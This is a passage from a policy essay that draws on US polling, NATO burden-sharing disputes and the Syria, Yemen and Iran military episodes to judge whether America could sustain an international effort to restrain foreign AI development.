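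Klarevas also reexamined a 1990s survey in which Feaver and Gelpi asked how many American deaths would be acceptable to stop Iraq from developing weapons of mass destruction. They had publicized the average answer, about 30,000, but a few enormous answers had pulled it up. The median was 500 and the most common answer was 100. Only a quarter of respondents would accept more than 5,000 deaths, even though nearly everyone recognized the danger as serious.

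These limits also changed as the war went on. When about 300 Americans had died in Iraq, 15% of respondents would accept no more deaths and 32% set their limit at 5,000. Soon after the toll passed 500, 23% would accept no more deaths and 19% set their limit at 5,000. Good news helped only briefly. Saddam's capture in December 2003 raised Bush's ratings on Iraq by 10 to 15 points, but the gain disappeared in about six weeks.

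Adam Berinsky suspected that supporters of a war tell pollsters it will succeed because they support it. His own explanation is that most people know little about a war and take their opinion from the politicians they trust. According to Good Authority's summary of his 2007 article in *Public opinion dynamics during wartime*, leaders of both parties backed the Second World War after Pearl Harbor, and the public followed them despite a terrible death toll. Over Iraq, the leaders split, and so did their voters. In a 2004 survey experiment, Berinsky told some people the true number of American deaths in Iraq. They were no less supportive of the war than people he had not told.

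Gelpi answered in the comments under the Mystery Pollster article. He and his colleagues had run their analysis separately for people who approved of Bush and people who disapproved, and expected success mattered most in both groups. Their statistical model of the two-way relationship indicated that beliefs about success shaped tolerance for deaths, rather than the reverse. Berinsky replied that such models depend heavily on their assumptions, and both men agreed that only experiments would settle the matter. Gelpi also defended his choice of question, arguing that a president can start a war without much public support, so what matters is whether people will let it continue.

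That defense is persuasive, and it fits the polls of 2007 and 2008, when more people wanted to stay in Iraq as the news improved, even though more of them thought the invasion had been wrong. Berinsky's theory better explains who supported the war. The political scientist Gary Jacobson, whom Good Authority quotes, found more support among Republicans who did *not* believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction than among Democrats who did. But party leaders can't account for everything either, since some Democratic voters turned against the war early even though a majority of Democratic senators had voted for it. Berinsky himself allows that large attacks on the country also matter. According to the summary that MIT Political Science quotes, support for American wars responded to Pearl Harbor and September 11 but mostly followed "partisan and group-based political conflict".

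The three theories imply different weak points in an effort to restrain AI abroad. Mueller's implies that sabotage could continue almost indefinitely if it killed no Americans. Gelpi's implies that it would also need visible results, which are hard to show when the target is secret and can be rebuilt. Berinsky's implies that public support would depend on whether the opposition party's leaders opposed the effort.

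### Deaths at home and votes

War deaths can affect elections without moving national polls much, because they are concentrated in particular places. Musgrave's review, *Iraq Casualties and GOP Vote Share*, quotes Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen's finding that in the 2006 Senate elections, a large difference in a county's death count (two standard deviations) lowered a Republican incumbent's vote share by more than two percentage points. Most counties had not lost anyone in battle in Iraq by then.

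Kriner and Shen later applied the same approach to the 2016 election. They found that Donald Trump improved more on Mitt Romney's 2012 vote in places that had suffered higher casualty rates in Iraq and Afghanistan, even after adjusting for income, education, race and the number of veterans. Their model implied that Hillary Clinton might have won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, and so the presidency, if those states had suffered modestly lower casualty rates.

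The study is reasonable evidence that communities remember war deaths, but much weaker evidence that those deaths decided the election. Trump won the three states by fewer than 80,000 votes combined, so almost anything that moved a few voters could have changed the result. The study also uses data on places, which can't show whether the people who switched to Trump were thinking about the wars. Towns that send many young people to the army differ from other towns in ways that statistical controls may miss, and many were already moving toward the Republicans. Trump also wasn't a straightforward antiwar candidate, since he condemned the Iraq war while promising to bomb Islamic State.

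### Syria, August and September 2013

In August 2012, during the Syrian civil war, Obama said that the use of chemical weapons by President Bashar al-Assad's government would cross "a red line". On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit suburbs of Damascus. The American government said the attack killed 1,429 people. Obama prepared to fire cruise missiles at Syrian military targets, with British and French help.

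Prime Minister David Cameron recalled Parliament, and on August 29 the House of Commons rejected his motion by 285 votes to 272. France was still willing to strike. Two days later Obama announced that he had decided to strike and believed he could do so on his own authority, but would ask Congress first. He later told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that the British vote had been a major factor in his hesitation.

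On September 4 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a narrow authorization by 10 votes to 7, with one senator voting "present". It allowed 60 days of military action, with a possible 30-day extension, and barred the use of ground troops for combat. Seven Democrats and three Republicans voted for it, while two Democrats and five Republicans voted against it.

Obama looked very unlikely to win a House vote on the strike. By September 6, the Washington Post's whip count, a tally of how members say they will vote, showed 224 of the 433 sitting members opposed or leaning against, 184 undecided and only 25 in favor. Such counts exaggerate opposition somewhat, because members who plan to cast an unpopular vote have reason to keep quiet. Even so, Obama would have needed nearly all of the undecided members and some of the opponents.

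Polls gave those members little reason to help him. Gallup found 36% in favor of a strike and 51% against in early September. In Pew's polls, support went from 29% around the start of the month to 28% a week later, while opposition rose from 48% to 63%, so the administration's public campaign seems to have gained no support overall and pushed many undecided people into opposition. Americans had been reluctant even before the attack. Maxey notes that in 2012 only 19% wanted airstrikes to oust Syria's government.

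Allied help would have increased public support for striking Syria, but perhaps not enough. A Washington Post–ABC News poll found 36% in favor of American missile strikes. Support rose to 46% when interviewers added that countries such as Britain and France would take part, but 51% were still opposed.

On September 9 a reporter asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry answered that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but wasn't about to. Russia took up the idea within hours. Obama asked Congress to postpone its votes, and on September 14 the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove the weapons. By the following June, international inspectors had overseen the removal of the roughly 1,300 tons that Syria had declared. This was probably a better result than a few days of missile strikes could have achieved,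 and Assad might never have accepted the plan without the threat of strikes. But he kept or rebuilt some of the arsenal, and his forces used sarin again in April 2017.

The full House and Senate never voted, so nobody can be sure that Congress would have rejected the strike or that Obama would have obeyed that vote. But the episode does show that a president with bombers and missiles ready could not get political support for a brief, low-risk operation in response to an atrocity.

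### Was it fatigue?

Many commentators blamed war-weariness, and Obama acknowledged that after Iraq and Afghanistan no military action would be popular. Some of the polling suggests that people had more specific doubts about what a strike would accomplish and why it was America's job. In a CNN poll taken that week, about eight in ten respondents thought that Assad's government had used chemical weapons, but more than seven in ten said that a strike would achieve no significant goal for the United States.

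Support for other uses of force also suggests that Americans were not tired of war in general. In 2011 a solid majority backed American participation in NATO's air campaign in Libya, after Obama had justified it as a way to protect civilians. Maxey reports that 63% of registered voters considered it "completely different" from Iraq, and she finds no clear evidence of an Iraq or Afghanistan "syndrome" that made Americans unwilling to fight elsewhere. In her account, the public became less willing to support remaking other countries' governments but still judged each use of force separately. More than 60% said throughout the period that they would support force to stop Iran's nuclear program, though opinion on an actual war, in 2026, is a separate question.

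Party explains part of the difference between 2013 and later years. When Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017, without asking Congress, a Washington Post–ABC News poll found 51% in support. Republican support for striking Syria had risen from 22% under Obama to 86%, while Democratic support had barely changed, from 38% to 37%. The timing of the 2017 poll probably raised support a little, because people tend to rally behind a strike that has already happened, though Democrats evidently did not. Berinsky would predict roughly this pattern, but in 2013 House Republicans ignored their own leaders, John Boehner and Eric Cantor, who had endorsed Obama's strike.

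The strongest evidence against the fatigue theory came a year after the abandoned strike. In the summer of 2014 Islamic State, a jihadist group that had taken over much of eastern Syria, captured the Iraqi city of Mosul. In June, 45% of Americans supported airstrikes against it in Iraq. The group then released videos of its fighters beheading two American journalists, James Foley and Steven Sotloff. By early September support had reached 71%, and 65% wanted to extend the strikes to Syria, which Americans had opposed bombing the year before. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had not become any less costly, but Americans had now seen an enemy killing Americans, and about nine in ten called the group a serious threat.

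Their support had limits. That September, Gallup found that 60% favored the military campaign but only 40% favored sending ground troops. Obama stayed within those limits, relying on aircraft, advisers and small numbers of special forces. Five Arab states joined the first strikes in Syria, and dozens of countries later joined the coalition. Congress approved money to train Syrian rebels, by 273 to 156 in the House, but never passed a new authorization for the war, so members remained free to criticize it later.

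The campaign continued under Trump until March 2019, when Kurdish-led fighters captured the last Syrian village the group held. Those fighters said about 11,000 of their own had died, while fewer than thirty Americans had died in combat.

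## America First, NATO spending and the 2025 strikes on the Houthis

Kurdish-led fighters suffered most of the deaths in the US-backed ground war against Islamic State in Syria. American politicians usually complain about the opposite arrangement, in which the United States does the work and rich allies do little. They have complained about NATO in this way since at least the 1960s, under presidents of both parties, but the United States has kept paying for the alliance. This suggests that resenting free riders does not necessarily lead a country to stop paying for them.

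### The Mansfield amendment

In 1971 the United States kept about 300,000 troops in Europe. Senate Majority Leader Mike Mansfield, a Montana Democrat, had objected for years. That May he proposed an amendment that would have cut off funds for any American troops in Europe above 150,000 after the end of the year. A dollar crisis had just strengthened his argument that the troops cost too much. Time's *The New Attack on Presidential Power* describes the amendment as the Senate move that most alarmed the White House.

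The Senate rejected the Mansfield amendment, which would have halved US forces in Europe, by 61 votes to 36 on May 19, 1971, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 53*. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, unintentionally helped to defeat it by offering, shortly before the vote, to negotiate troop cuts on both sides. An article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1971) reports that many senators then thought it foolish to cut troops without getting anything from the Kremlin in return.

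Some of the senators who voted no shared Mansfield's complaint. Muskie (1971), a Maine Democrat, told the Senate that he had supported Mansfield in seeking lower troop levels and in pressing the allies to pay more, but that the amendment was the wrong way to do it at that time. In November Mansfield tried again with a cap of 250,000 troops, which required only a third of the original cut. Voteview shows that he lost 54 to 39, winning three more votes than the earlier amendment had.

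Congress was more willing to make the allies pay. In 1973 it passed the Jackson–Nunn amendment, which required the allies to offset the dollars that flowed out of the United States because its troops were in Europe, for example by buying American weapons. If they fell short, the president had to cut the number of troops there by the same percentage. The allies met the target and the troops stayed. In 1984 Senator Sam Nunn proposed withdrawing up to 90,000 troops unless the allies spent more on defense, but the Senate rejected the proposal, 55 to 41.

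At the end of the 1980s the United States still had more than 300,000 troops in Europe. Two decades of complaints about free riding had produced some money but no large withdrawal, roughly as Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances would predict for a country that still had a great deal to lose. Most of the troops went home in the following years, after the Soviet threat had collapsed.

### From 2% to 5%

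NATO's recent disputes over money have mostly been about the share of national income each member spends on defense. In 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, members that spent less than 2% of GDP on defense promised to aim for that level within ten years. Only the United States, Britain and Greece met it then. Donald Trump treated the shortfall almost as an unpaid debt. At a rally in February 2024, he said he had told an ally that he would not protect a country that failed to pay, and would encourage Russia to do whatever it liked.

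In June 2025, five months into Trump's second term, the allies met in The Hague and raised the target to 5% of GDP by 2035. NATO (2025) divides this into 3.5% for core defense requirements, roughly troops, weapons and operations, and 1.5% for related investments such as infrastructure and industry. The 1.5% is much easier to meet, because governments already build roads and protect computer networks. Italian ministers suggested counting a planned bridge to Sicily.

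Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, rejected the 5% target, arguing that Spain could meet its military obligations to NATO with 2.1% of GDP, according to The Star's *Nato leaders agree to 5% defence spending goal in annual summit* (2025). The United States is also below the new target. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* put its recommended defense budget at 3.22% of GDP, although other bills fund nuclear weapons and military construction.

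NATO leaders declared in *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (July 2026) that European members and Canada had increased core defense spending by more than $139 billion in 2025. That was a 19% increase after inflation, based on figures in *NATO After Ankara* (2026), an analysis by the Estonian think tank ICDS.

Allied spending may have risen because of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 rather than American complaints. Trump pressed every ally, but the allies nearest Russia raised their spending the most. Poland was spending about 4.5% of GDP on defense in 2025, while Spain, at the other end of the continent, resisted. That pattern looks more like fear of Russia than fear of Trump. But the 5% figure came from Washington, and it is hard to imagine the allies choosing it without American pressure. The two causes may also have reinforced each other, since allies have more reason to fear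 losing American protection when Russia threatens them.

### What America First asks for

"America First" is Trump's name for a foreign policy that judges every commitment by what it does for Americans. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) applies this to alliances and rejects the idea of the United States "propping up the entire world order like Atlas". It says earlier leaders misjudged how long Americans would carry burdens that they did not connect with their own interests, and that the country can no longer tolerate or afford free riding.

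Under the strategy, the United States stays involved abroad by organizing and supporting a network of partners, while allies take "primary responsibility for their regions". Countries that take on more of their region's security and align their export controls with American ones may get better commercial terms, shared technology and help with buying weapons. The export-control condition could matter for a chip embargo.

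The Pentagon followed with its own strategy in January 2026. In the introduction, reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), the Pentagon denies that this is "a strategy of isolation". Allies in Europe and elsewhere are to lead against dangers that threaten them more than the United States, with "critical but more limited support" from Americans. The Pentagon also promises to keep the ability to strike targets anywhere in the world, including from American soil.

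Carrie Lee, in *The US National Defense Strategy*, reads the document as giving the United States a significantly smaller role in the world. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, by contrast, objects that the Pentagon is asking allies to share the burden while keeping forces that make their help effectively optional. If Stimson is right, allies have less reason to believe they must act, because they can see that the United States could still act itself.

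Burden-sharing can mean three different policies. The United States can demand that allies spend more on their own forces, as it did in The Hague. This adds to the total defense available but doesn't necessarily save Americans money. It can charge allies for what American forces do, as it did in the Gulf War and as the administration is now trying to do by getting South Korea to pay more toward the cost of stationing American troops there. Or it can withdraw its forces and leave allies to replace them or go without. Only withdrawal would end American enforcement, but officials often threaten it to get the other two.

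Military aid to Ukraine is the clearest recent case of the United States handing a burden to its allies. European allies and Canada now finance the vast majority of it, and in Ankara the allies pledged €70 billion for 2026. ICDS notes that much of this pledge was repackaged money, but concludes that Europe and Canada have essentially replaced what the United States used to give. They could do so because the aid is largely money and equipment, and Europe is wealthy.

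### American troops in Europe in 2026

About 80,000 American troops are in Europe. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced that it would withdraw around 5,000 of them from Germany within a year. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had just said that Iran's leaders were humiliating the United States, which was then at war with Iran. The Pentagon's spokesman attributed the decision to a thorough review of its forces, according to PBS's *U.S. to withdraw 5,000 troops from Germany* (2026). But an unnamed Pentagon official quoted in Prothom Alo's *US withdrawing 5,000 troops from NATO ally Germany* (2026) called recent German rhetoric "inappropriate and unhelpful" and said that Trump was right to react to it.

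That isn't an ordinary penalty for free riding, because Germany was raising its defense budget quickly and planned to reach 3.5% of GDP by 2029. An ally that pays can still lose American troops over something its leader says, which weakens the incentive to pay.

The same month, roughly 4,000 soldiers did not leave for Poland as planned. In June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth prepared to announce deeper troop cuts at a NATO meeting in Brussels. He dropped the plan after Marco Rubio, the national security adviser, and other senior officials saw it, according to the Wall Street Journal report *Hegseth Prepared a Bombshell Plan to Cut Troops in Europe* (Kubota, Gramer and colleagues, 2026). Hegseth instead announced a review lasting up to six months.

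Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was considering withdrawals of that size by September. Two months later allies expected an overall cut of only about 5,000. Sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) gave two reasons. American officials were pleased with the rise in allied spending, and had realized how much they needed European bases for the war in the Middle East. The second reason is unrelated to fairness. Countries bordering Russia had also offered to pay some of the costs of hosting more Americans.

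Nobody outside the administration knew the review's outcome at the start of December. *'European Hunger Games'* (Cook, 2026) reported that the review was late and unpublished, and that Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, had complained that Congress lacked information about it. The title is a former Lithuanian envoy's description of how allies compete for American troops. The small Baltic states of Lithuania and Estonia were competing with each other, although they fear the same enemy.

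Congress has tried to slow any large withdrawal. The defense policy act for fiscal 2026 bars the Pentagon from keeping fewer than 76,000 troops in Europe for more than 45 days (Washington Examiner, *NDAA draft would limit Pentagon's ability to reduce European presence*, 2025). The Pentagon can go lower if it first consults allies and analyzes the risks. A similar provision protects the 28,500 troops in South Korea.

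These limits are weaker than they sound. A force of 80,000 could lose 4,000 troops without going below the European floor. A cut of 5,000 would leave it 1,000 short, but the administration could argue that it had done what the law requires, because the review already includes a risk assessment and answers from the allies. Großwald also points out that the floor applies only to fiscal 2026 funds, which ran out on September 30. The House passed a bill for 2027 by 216 votes to 212, and The Korea Times (2026) found that it tightened the restriction on South Korea by covering more sources of money. A House draft also kept the 76,000 floor for Europe. Congress was still working on the final bill in early December.

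In 1971 the president fought to keep troops in Europe while the Senate's majority leader tried to bring half of them home. In 1990 Congress again made the threats, this time over troops in Japan. The branches have since switched roles, with the president now threatening withdrawals and Congress resisting them. Deni (2026), in *Troop cuts in Europe*, objects that Washington is giving up a bargaining chip it could have traded with Russia. Senators made a similar argument after Brezhnev's offer.

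### The price of self-reliant allies

The political scientist Brian Blankenship argues in *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma* (2023) that allies that cannot defend themselves cost a great power more to protect but have to heed its requests. As they build up their own forces, they need its protection less and can refuse it more safely. The United States therefore has to choose between saving money and keeping influence, and in Blankenship's account it has sometimes chosen not to press allies to spend more on defense.

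The severity of the dilemma depends partly on how powerful an ally could become. A small state will remain dependent even if it doubles its army, but a rearmed West Germany or Japan might have gone its own way. In Blankenship's theory, the threat that the allies face and their protector's shortage of resources also matter. An ally facing a serious threat has more to lose from abandonment. A protector with obvious money troubles is more believable when it threatens to leave, which is one answer to Olson and Zeckhauser's doubt that the largest ally can make such a threat at all.

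Blankenship uses Cold War cases to argue that pressure often works, but that threats work best when combined with assurances. An ally has to believe both that the Americans will leave if it does not contribute and that they will stay if it does. If it believes only the first, it has good reason to prepare to defend itself without them. South Korea is a well-known example. President Richard Nixon withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons program soon afterward, and the United States spent several years getting it to stop.

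Something milder may be happening in Europe. ICDS argues that NATO's European members must now be able to act through the alliance without risking "US interference or veto" when the Americans stay out. It also finds them more confident about disregarding Trump. In 2026 several allies restricted the use of their bases for the war on Iran, and allied governments declined to help American forces in the Strait of Hormuz.

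Higher defense budgets may not explain such refusals. France and Germany refused to support the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when both were spending much less. Weak allies also refuse to support unpopular wars, and much of Europe still feels dependent on the United States, as shown by the eastern members competing for American soldiers.

For enforcing AI restraint, the influence might matter more than the money. The United States would want allied bases and intelligence, and it would need Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation to keep chips and chipmaking machines away from a target. A European government that had met NATO's 5% spending commitment and no longer expected American protection would be freer to allow such sales.

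### Seven weeks of strikes in Yemen

The Houthis are an Iranian-backed armed movement that controls Yemen's capital and much of the country's northwest. In November 2023, during Israel's war in Gaza, they began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea, which leads to the Suez Canal, so many shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa. The United States and Britain bombed Houthi targets from January 2024, and the European Union sent warships to escort merchant vessels, but the attacks continued until a ceasefire in Gaza in early 2025. In March, the Houthis threatened to resume them.

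On March 15, 2025, Trump began a much heavier bombing campaign. His advisers' views on it soon became public because the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, had mistakenly added The Atlantic's editor, Jeffrey Goldberg, to a Signal group chat. Goldberg described the conversation in *The Trump Administration Accidentally Texted Me Its War Plans* (2025), and the magazine published more of the messages two days later.

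The day before the strikes, Vice President JD Vance wrote that he thought they were a mistake. By his figures, 3% of American trade and 40% of European trade went through Suez. He worried that the public wouldn't understand why the strikes were necessary and that oil prices might jump. He also doubted that Trump realized how inconsistent the strikes were with his message on Europe. Vance suggested waiting a month to make the case to voters, but was willing to go along with the others.

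Hegseth answered that the strikes would be hard to explain whenever they happened, because "nobody knows who the Houthis are". Waltz argued that European navies could not defend against the Houthis' missiles and drones, so the United States would have to reopen the route sooner or later. He added that, at the president's request, officials were working out how to charge the Europeans for it.

Vance gave way but wrote, "I just hate bailing Europe out again." Hegseth replied that he fully shared Vance's loathing of European "free-loading", which he called "PATHETIC". But he agreed with Waltz that no other friendly country could do the job. A participant identified as "S M", apparently Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, said that the president had approved the strikes and that the United States should soon tell Egypt and Europe what it expected in return. He asked, "if Europe doesn't remunerate,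 then what?"

Nobody in the published messages had a good answer to how the United States could make Europe pay. The official trying to collect was making Olson and Zeckhauser's point about the largest ally. Once the United States had decided to bomb, it had nothing left to withhold in the Red Sea, and no European government appears to have paid. Congress did better with Japan in 1990 because it threatened to withdraw something else Japan valued, the American troops stationed there.

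The messages are unusually good evidence because the participants did not know that a journalist was reading them. They resented free riding in private as much as in public, so the complaint was not just a negotiating tactic, but they went ahead with the strikes anyway. However, all of them were political appointees discussing a campaign they expected to be cheap, and nobody had consulted the voters, who were Vance's main worry.

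The Europeans had also done more than the chat implied. Their warships had been escorting merchant ships for a year, and British aircraft joined an American strike on April 29. But as Waltz said, they lacked the means to stop the attacks by force.

### A truce for American ships

The campaign lasted 52 days. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, by the Pentagon's count, and had no combat deaths. They used about $1 billion worth of weapons and munitions in the first month, the New York Times reported that May. The Houthis shot down seven Reaper drones, which cost around $30 million each, and the navy lost two fighter jets in accidents at sea. Yemenis suffered far more. A strike on a fuel port killed more than 70 people, according to the Houthis, and another on a detention center killed dozens of African migrants.

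According to the same report, the general in charge had proposed a campaign of eight to ten months, but Trump wanted results within 30 days. After 30 days, American forces still did not control the skies over Yemen, and the Houthis were still firing. Officers also worried about using up long-range weapons they might need against China.

On May 6 Trump announced that the Houthis had "capitulated" and that the bombing would stop. Oman had mediated a truce under which neither side would attack the other, and the Houthis would leave American ships alone. Oman's foreign minister said this would ensure freedom of navigation, but the Houthis did not promise to spare other countries' ships. The truce also did not cover Israel, which the Pentagon's strategy would call "a model ally" eight months later. A Houthi missile had struck near Israel's main airport two days before Trump's announcement.

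In July the Houthis sank two Greek-operated cargo ships, the Magic Seas and the Eternity C, and killed several sailors. The United States did not resume its strikes.

American officials had justified the campaign as a defense of free navigation, which benefits every trading country. The truce turned that shared benefit into something closer to a private one, safety for American vessels. One way for a leading state to deal with free riders is to stop providing the shared benefit and protect only itself.

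There is little evidence that resentment of Europe cut the campaign short. The Times' account emphasizes cost, poor results and Trump's impatience, any of which might have ended the bombing even if Europeans had been paying for it. Resentment probably had more effect on the terms of the truce. Trump regarded Red Sea shipping as mainly Europe's concern, so he had little reason to hold out for terms that protected European cargo.

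Casualty sensitivity can't explain the campaign's end either, since no Americans had died in combat. Gelpi's view that support depends on expected success fits better, although the president lost patience before the public had much chance to.

### Bargaining, or a way out?

Complaints about free riding may be a bargaining tool, and a leader who complains loudly may still intend to stay for decades. NATO's history supports this reading fairly well. American troops stayed in Europe long after Mansfield's campaign to cut them, the allies now pay more, and the withdrawals that Hegseth wanted in 2026 kept shrinking. Alternatively, a public that is told for long enough that it is being cheated may eventually side with leaders who want to stop. The handover of responsibility for aiding Ukraine supports this second reading, and the truce in Yemen supports it more weakly.

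Whether the American government sustains a commitment seems to depend on what kind of commitment it is. American troops in Europe have bases that the Pentagon needs for other wars, defenders in Congress, and host countries that offer to pay. A bombing campaign has none of these. The president can start one quickly and end it with an announcement, and no senator will write a law to keep it going. Parts of an effort to restrain AI could resemble the bases. A permanent inspection agency or a chip-tracking system would acquire staff, budgets and supporters, but repeated strikes on data centers would be much more like the bombing campaign in Yemen.

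The group chat suggests that an administration that despises free riders would still act first if it thought no one else could. It would then look for a way to stop. Whether it could stop as it did in Yemen would depend on the danger. A rival government that wanted AI for military advantage might offer the United States a separate deal, such as a promise not to use its systems against Americans, that left other countries exposed. If the danger was that the AI would escape its makers' control, such a promise would be worthless because the rival could not keep it.

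## The Iran strikes of 2025 and the Iran war of 2026

Iran is the closest recent test of whether Americans will support using force to stop a dangerous program in another country. The United States attacked Iran twice in eight months, both times alongside Israel and without most of its other allies. The first attack took one night in June 2025. The second began on February 28, 2026. President Donald Trump expected it to take weeks, but it was still under way in early December. By then Republicans had lost control of both chambers of Congress, and their own vice president blamed the war for the defeat.

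### One night in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear and military sites on June 13, 2025, and Iran answered with missiles. Just over a week later, the United States joined. In one night, B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the buried enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site, Isfahan. No Americans died. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed within two days of the American strikes.

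Even these strikes were unpopular. In a CNN poll taken just afterward, 56% of Americans disapproved of them and 44% approved. But no Americans died and fuel prices did not rise for long, so there was little to sustain the disapproval. Hendrycks and Khoja cited American action against Iran when they argued that governments would not find it hard to justify sabotaging AI projects. That one night gives their argument some support, because it suggests that a president could order such strikes without much consequence even if most Americans disapproved.

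After the strikes, Iran reportedly still had highly enriched uranium in an undamaged underground facility, although Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" its nuclear program. Iran also refused to let international inspectors into the sites the Americans had hit, so outsiders could not check what was left. In his State of the Union address in February 2026, Trump said Iran had restarted the program.

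An enforcer whose target can rebuild has to keep attacking or accept what it went to war to prevent. The United States attacked Iran again eight months after the 2025 strikes, with much larger aims.

### From "weeks" to nine months

On February 28, 2026, while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating over Iran's nuclear program, the United States and Israel launched hundreds of air strikes across the country. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and neighboring Gulf states. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf through which tankers had carried about a fifth of the world's oil.

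Stopping an Iranian bomb was only one of five goals Trump named in a video that day, according to Smeltz and El Baz (2026) in *Americans Say the Iran War Is Bad for the United States*, a survey report for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. The others were to destroy Iran's missiles, "annihilate" its navy, end its support for armed groups abroad, and make it possible for Iranians to change their government. His account of progress also shifted. On March 6 he demanded unconditional surrender, three days later he called the war "very complete, pretty much", and on March 24 he said it was won, but Iran kept firing.

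The American military began a separate air campaign on March 19 to reopen the strait. Pakistan mediated a two-week ceasefire that took effect on April 8. Talks in Islamabad failed a few days later, and on April 13 the US Navy began blockading Iran's ports. Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely on April 21, but the two sides still skirmished at sea.

On June 17 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum meant to end the fighting and open nuclear talks. Smeltz and El Baz (2026), in *7 in 10 Americans Say Iran War Not Worth Fighting*, summarize the terms:

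- The United States and Israel would stop their military operations against Iran and in Lebanon.
- Iran could export its oil again, and would get a plan to raise at least $300 billion for reconstruction.
- Iran would reaffirm that it would not build or buy nuclear weapons, and would dilute its highly enriched uranium under international supervision.

Both sides lifted their blockades. Iran then attacked several ships in the strait, the United States retaliated, and on June 28 the two countries agreed to resume the ceasefire. It collapsed on July 8 after new Iranian attacks on merchant ships, and the United States resumed its blockade on July 14. Late that month both sides paused their attacks to try to restart talks, without lasting success.

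The war then spread. In September the Houthis, who had made a separate truce with the United States in 2025, launched an offensive in Yemen, and in October they fired drones and missiles at Saudi Arabia. By early November, oil was moving through Hormuz again under American naval escort, but on November 24 Euronews' *Iran orders Hormuz shut 'further' as Qatar seeks to revive peace talks* (2026) reported that Iran had issued a new order to tighten the closure day by day.

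The United States and Iran had not reached a settlement by early December. Iran claimed that more tankers were hitting mines despite American protection, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described the talks as stalled on December 7. The two countries were still exchanging strikes, though much less intensely than in the first weeks, and an Iranian official commented on a downed American F-16. The United States was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran still claimed control of the strait.

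### The bill

By late July, 18 American service members had died and 624 had been wounded. The fighting has killed thousands of people, most of them in Iran and neighboring countries.

In June the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated the war's cost to the United States at $34 billion to $42 billion, including deployments, munitions, fuel and lost equipment. By November the Pentagon's estimate was $48.3 billion, and the administration has requested $67 billion. The Gulf War's extra cost of $61 billion would be well over $100 billion in today's money, so this war has cost less so far. But allies paid for nearly all of the Gulf War, and they have apparently made no comparable pledges this time.

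Even with enough money, factories can take years to replace a long-range missile fired at Iran, and until they do, the military has one fewer to use elsewhere. Officers also worried about depleting munitions during the strikes in Yemen.

Most Americans met the war at the gas station. Gas prices had risen more than 30% by early May. In late August, Catalini and Sloan (2026), in *Republicans face a midterm verdict as Iran war drags on*, interviewed a restaurant server in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, who was paying nearly $1 a gallon more than a year earlier. In AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026), a July poll, 40% of Americans called the cost of gas a major source of stress, up from 27% in February, before the war. (AP-NORC is a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research center NORC.)

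Americans burn about 375 million gallons of gasoline a day, so by a rough estimate an increase of nearly $1 a gallon costs drivers more than $10 billion a month. The Pentagon's $48.3 billion averages a little under $6 billion a month. At August's prices, drivers were therefore paying nearly twice as much extra for gasoline as the government was spending to fight the war. The increase since the previous year may not all be due to the war, and part of the money goes to American oil companies, so the country as a whole loses less than drivers do. But drivers had to pay at once, while the government can borrow its share and leave the bill to later taxpayers, as it did for Iraq and Afghanistan.

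### The refusals over Hormuz

On March 15, two weeks into the war, Trump demanded that NATO and China help reopen the strait. European allies refused, and several restricted the use of their bases for the war. Trump criticized them heavily.

The governments that refused to send warships had not been part of the decision to attack. Catalini and Sloan recall that George W. Bush spent more than a year arguing for the invasion of Iraq and trying to build a coalition, and that Trump did neither before attacking Iran. The UN secretary-general and many governments had condemned the American and Israeli strikes. A European leader who sent warships would have put sailors at risk in waters where Iran was attacking ships, in a war that voters had not chosen. These were probably the main reasons for the refusals, though the reasons differed between governments.

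Whether this was free riding depends on one's view of the war. If the strikes protected Europe from an Iranian bomb, European governments were enjoying the protection and leaving Americans to pay for it. But the strait had been open on February 27, so to a European government the closure looked like damage caused by an American decision, and Washington was asking for help reopening it. A sole enforcer of AI restraint could easily face the same argument. Allies who doubted that a foreign project was dangerous would blame the enforcer for the retaliation, the shortages and the higher prices.

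Timing also hurt Trump's case. In 1990, James Baker was asking allies for money four months before the first bombs fell, when they could still hope to influence what the United States did. By March 15, 2026, allies could influence little.

Trump also found no effective way to punish the refusals. His administration threatened to cut troops in Europe, but the threatened cuts kept shrinking, partly because the Pentagon needed European bases for the same war. The United States went ahead with the air campaign and the escorts, as Olson and Zeckhauser would have expected.

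Some partners did fight. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain attacked Iran after it struck their territory. This fits the pattern of the Gulf War, when the countries closest to the danger contributed the most. However, these four states were defending themselves and would probably not have volunteered if Iran had left them alone.

### No rally

More than seven in ten Americans supported the Gulf War and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq when each began. In March 2026, a Marist poll found that 56% of Americans opposed the military action in Iran.

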